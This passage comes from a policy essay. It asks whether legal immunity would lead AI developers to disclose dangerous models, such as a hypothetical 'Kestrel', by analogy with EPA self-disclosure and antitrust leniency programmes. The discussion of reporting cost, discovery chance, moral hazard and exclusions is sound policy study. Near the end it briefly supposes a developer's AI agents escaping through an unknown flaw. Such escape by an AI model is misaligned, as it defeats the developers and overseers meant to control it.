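In this theory, a small enough penalty always produces a report. That may not be true for AI, because reporting would cost A money through delay and leaks even with no penalty. At a 20% chance of discovery, removing two-thirds of the liability would be enough if liability were the only cost of reporting, but the other costs raise the requirement to 90%. At a 10% chance, no amount of legal protection is enough without a matched pause or some other help.

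Kaplow and Shavell suggest that people may still stay silent because the discount is too small, because they underestimate the risk or don't realise they have done anything wrong, or because some know that their own chance of getting caught is unusually low. All three reasons could apply to AI, and OpenAI's staff had misjudged the early warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

The theory also helps determine how much leniency a late report deserves. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a discount that is large when the authorities have little evidence and shrinks as they gather more. By that standard, Anthropic's July disclosures deserved more leniency than OpenAI's, because Hugging Face's investigators already had a clue pointing to OpenAI.

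### Companies that disclosed environmental violations

Aviation provides little evidence for testing the theory. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to measure how well their reporting system worked. Researchers have studied environmental law more closely.

Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. An EPA fine has one part that punishes the company and another that recovers whatever it gained by breaking the rule. The agency waives the first part if the company finds the violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. If the company finds the violation some other way but meets the other conditions, the agency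 cuts the first part by 75%. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused, or could have caused, serious harm.

Pfaff and Sanchirico found that companies mostly disclosed failures to file reports or keep records, although the EPA pointed to the number of disclosures as proof of success. These failures made up 91.5% of about 3,400 self-reported violations from 1994 to 1999, but only 17.0% of the violations that the EPA found itself. In one batch of 600 self-reported violations, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines that the EPA proposed before any discount also suggested that self-reported violations were less serious.

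This result is discouraging for an AI safe harbour, because developers might use it to report minor faults while keeping quiet about models like Kestrel. The EPA's rules explain part of the pattern, since they deny leniency for the most harmful violations. The formula suggests that lawsuits also discourage companies from reporting serious pollution, because neighbours can sue over it but rarely over a missing form, and the EPA has no power to waive their claims.

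*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures and if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This fits the formula well, because enforcement makes discovery seem more likely and immunity reduces what a facility stands to lose by reporting.

Legal privilege seemed to matter less. Some states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits out of court. *Turning Themselves In*, a working paper from the same research, found no evidence that these laws led to more disclosures, but some evidence that state immunity laws did. If AI developers respond similarly, a promise not to punish them would encourage more reports than a promise to keep their reports out of court. But AI companies face larger lawsuits than most of these facilities did, so privilege might matter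 more to them.

*Corporate self policing and the environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the EPA policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that regulators had caught breaking the law. This choice of comparison group may explain the different result. Regulators had presumably caught many of the second group by inspecting them, so both groups may have felt watched. Like Pfaff and Sanchirico, the study found that companies mostly used the policy for violations of reporting requirements. It also found that large companies used the policy more than small ones.

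The results after disclosure are more encouraging. Toffel and Short found that regulators inspected facilities less often after the facilities reported their own violations of clean air law, especially if the facilities had good records. Facilities that reported also complied better afterwards, though some may have been improving anyway, so the policy may not have been the cause.

Fewer inspections benefit a company, and AI regulators could offer the same reward. Offering it to frontier developers would be dangerous, because a company that honestly reported one fault could still have missed a much worse one.

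### Antitrust leniency

Price-fixing is closer to Kestrel in one respect, because outsiders may never discover it unless somebody confesses. Under the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy*, a company that reports its part in a price-fixing conspiracy and cooperates can avoid prosecution, and so can staff who help. The European Union has a similar policy, which spared Daimler a fine in the diesel emissions cartel case.

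Authorities depend heavily on these confessions. *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023), a paper for the OECD, cites a 2017 survey in which leniency accounted for about half of detected cartels in countries such as Canada and Germany, and for 80% in the EU. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of American cases. Discoveries jumped after the United States introduced its current policy and then fell back, as one would expect if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then deterred new ones. Nobody can count undetected cartels, so the evidence for deterrence is weaker than the evidence for detection.

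Between 2015 and 2021, applications for leniency fell by 58% across OECD countries. One explanation is that victims found it easier to sue companies that had confessed, which in the formula increases the liability that the authorities' promise does not cover. Lawsuits cannot fully explain the decline, because applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on private lawsuits had not recently changed. Another explanation is that authorities relied so much on confessions that they neglected other ways of finding cartels, which lowered the chance of discovery. Lapenta thinks several causes combined.

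*Leniency is back*, a July 2025 post by the law firm Linklaters, reported that leniency applications had risen for three years in most countries. Authorities had clarified their leniency rules and invested in detection at around the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused the rise. For AI, it would be safer to have both clear rules and strong detection. If a safe harbour led governments to cut back on outside evaluators or their own testing, developers could end up reporting less.

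Every member of a cartel knows the secret, and usually only the first to confess gets full immunity, so each has a reason to confess before the others do. A doesn't face this pressure from other companies, because only A knows about Kestrel. Its employees and any embedded evaluators could create some of the same pressure if they had somewhere safe to report concerns.

Copying the rule that favours the first to confess would be a mistake, though. If A and B had both trained models with the same dangerous ability, the aim would be for both to report it, and B would have little reason to do so if A had already claimed all the protection.

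### Does immunity reward recklessness?

Critics can reasonably object that a developer that expects forgiveness will take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. In the example, when the chance of discovery is 10%, A's cheapest choice without a safe harbour is to stay silent, which costs $50 million. With full protection and a matched pause, reporting costs A $30 million. The safe harbour therefore makes building a dangerous model $20 million cheaper for A, so A has less reason to avoid building one.

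*The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) found a similar problem in a mathematical model of cartels. Companies that collude more earn more but are more likely to attract an investigation. If they care enough about future profits, leniency doesn't deter them and may even lead them to collude more.

Kaplow and Shavell would charge A almost as much for reporting as it would expect to lose by staying silent. A would still report if the safe harbour charged it a little under $20 million, perhaps to cover the cost of the investigation. But nobody outside A knows its true chance of discovery, and if the charge were slightly too high, A would stay silent.

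Limiting what the immunity covers is easier. The committees that review airline employees' reports can reject a report if they decide the crew wilfully broke the rules, according to *I Have Seen the Future, and It Will Be Closely Monitored*, an article in *Flying* magazine. An AI committee could likewise protect a developer whose agents escaped through an unknown flaw, but not one whose managers knew about the flaw and ordered the test to continue. Taking back whatever a company gained, as the EPA does, would also help. A developer that saved $30 million by skipping security work would have to pay that amount even if it received no fine.

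Punishment can deter carelessness, but it cannot prevent every failure. Wei and Heim cite normal accident theory, which implies that severe incidents in complex systems are inevitable over time. The threat of a penalty for those incidents mainly discourages people from reporting them.

Exclusions should depend much more on what the developer knew and did than on how serious the danger is. If an AI safe harbour followed the EPA in refusing to cover anything that could cause serious harm, it would exclude Kestrel, the kind of case where it is most needed.

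Every exclusion also makes the promise less certain. ACC Docket's *To Report or Not to Report*, written for company lawyers, advises them to find out how much credit an agency has given for past reports. If it has given little or none, that alone might be a good reason to fix the problem without reporting it. A developer should therefore be able to ask, before revealing the details, whether its case would qualify.

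The other safeguard is to leave victims' claims intact. American antitrust law already does much of this. A company must compensate victims before it receives its final leniency letter, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Before receiving a final leniency letter, applicants must now actually pay restitution* (2022). If it also cooperates with victims who sue, it can limit its liability to actual damages, while the other conspirators still face triple damages. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer would still compensate the people its model had harmed and would be spared only the additional punishment.

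Preserving compensation for victims makes some developers less likely to report. Suppose that $100 million of A's $300 million liability was compensation for people whom Kestrel had already harmed. The safe harbour could then remove at most two-thirds of the liability. Reporting would cost A $170 million without a matched pause, so A would report only if the chance of discovery was at least 34%. If Kestrel had harmed nobody, the safe harbour could offer full protection with little injustice. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, full protection would deny victims compensation, so reports would depend much more on whether the developer expected somebody to find out.
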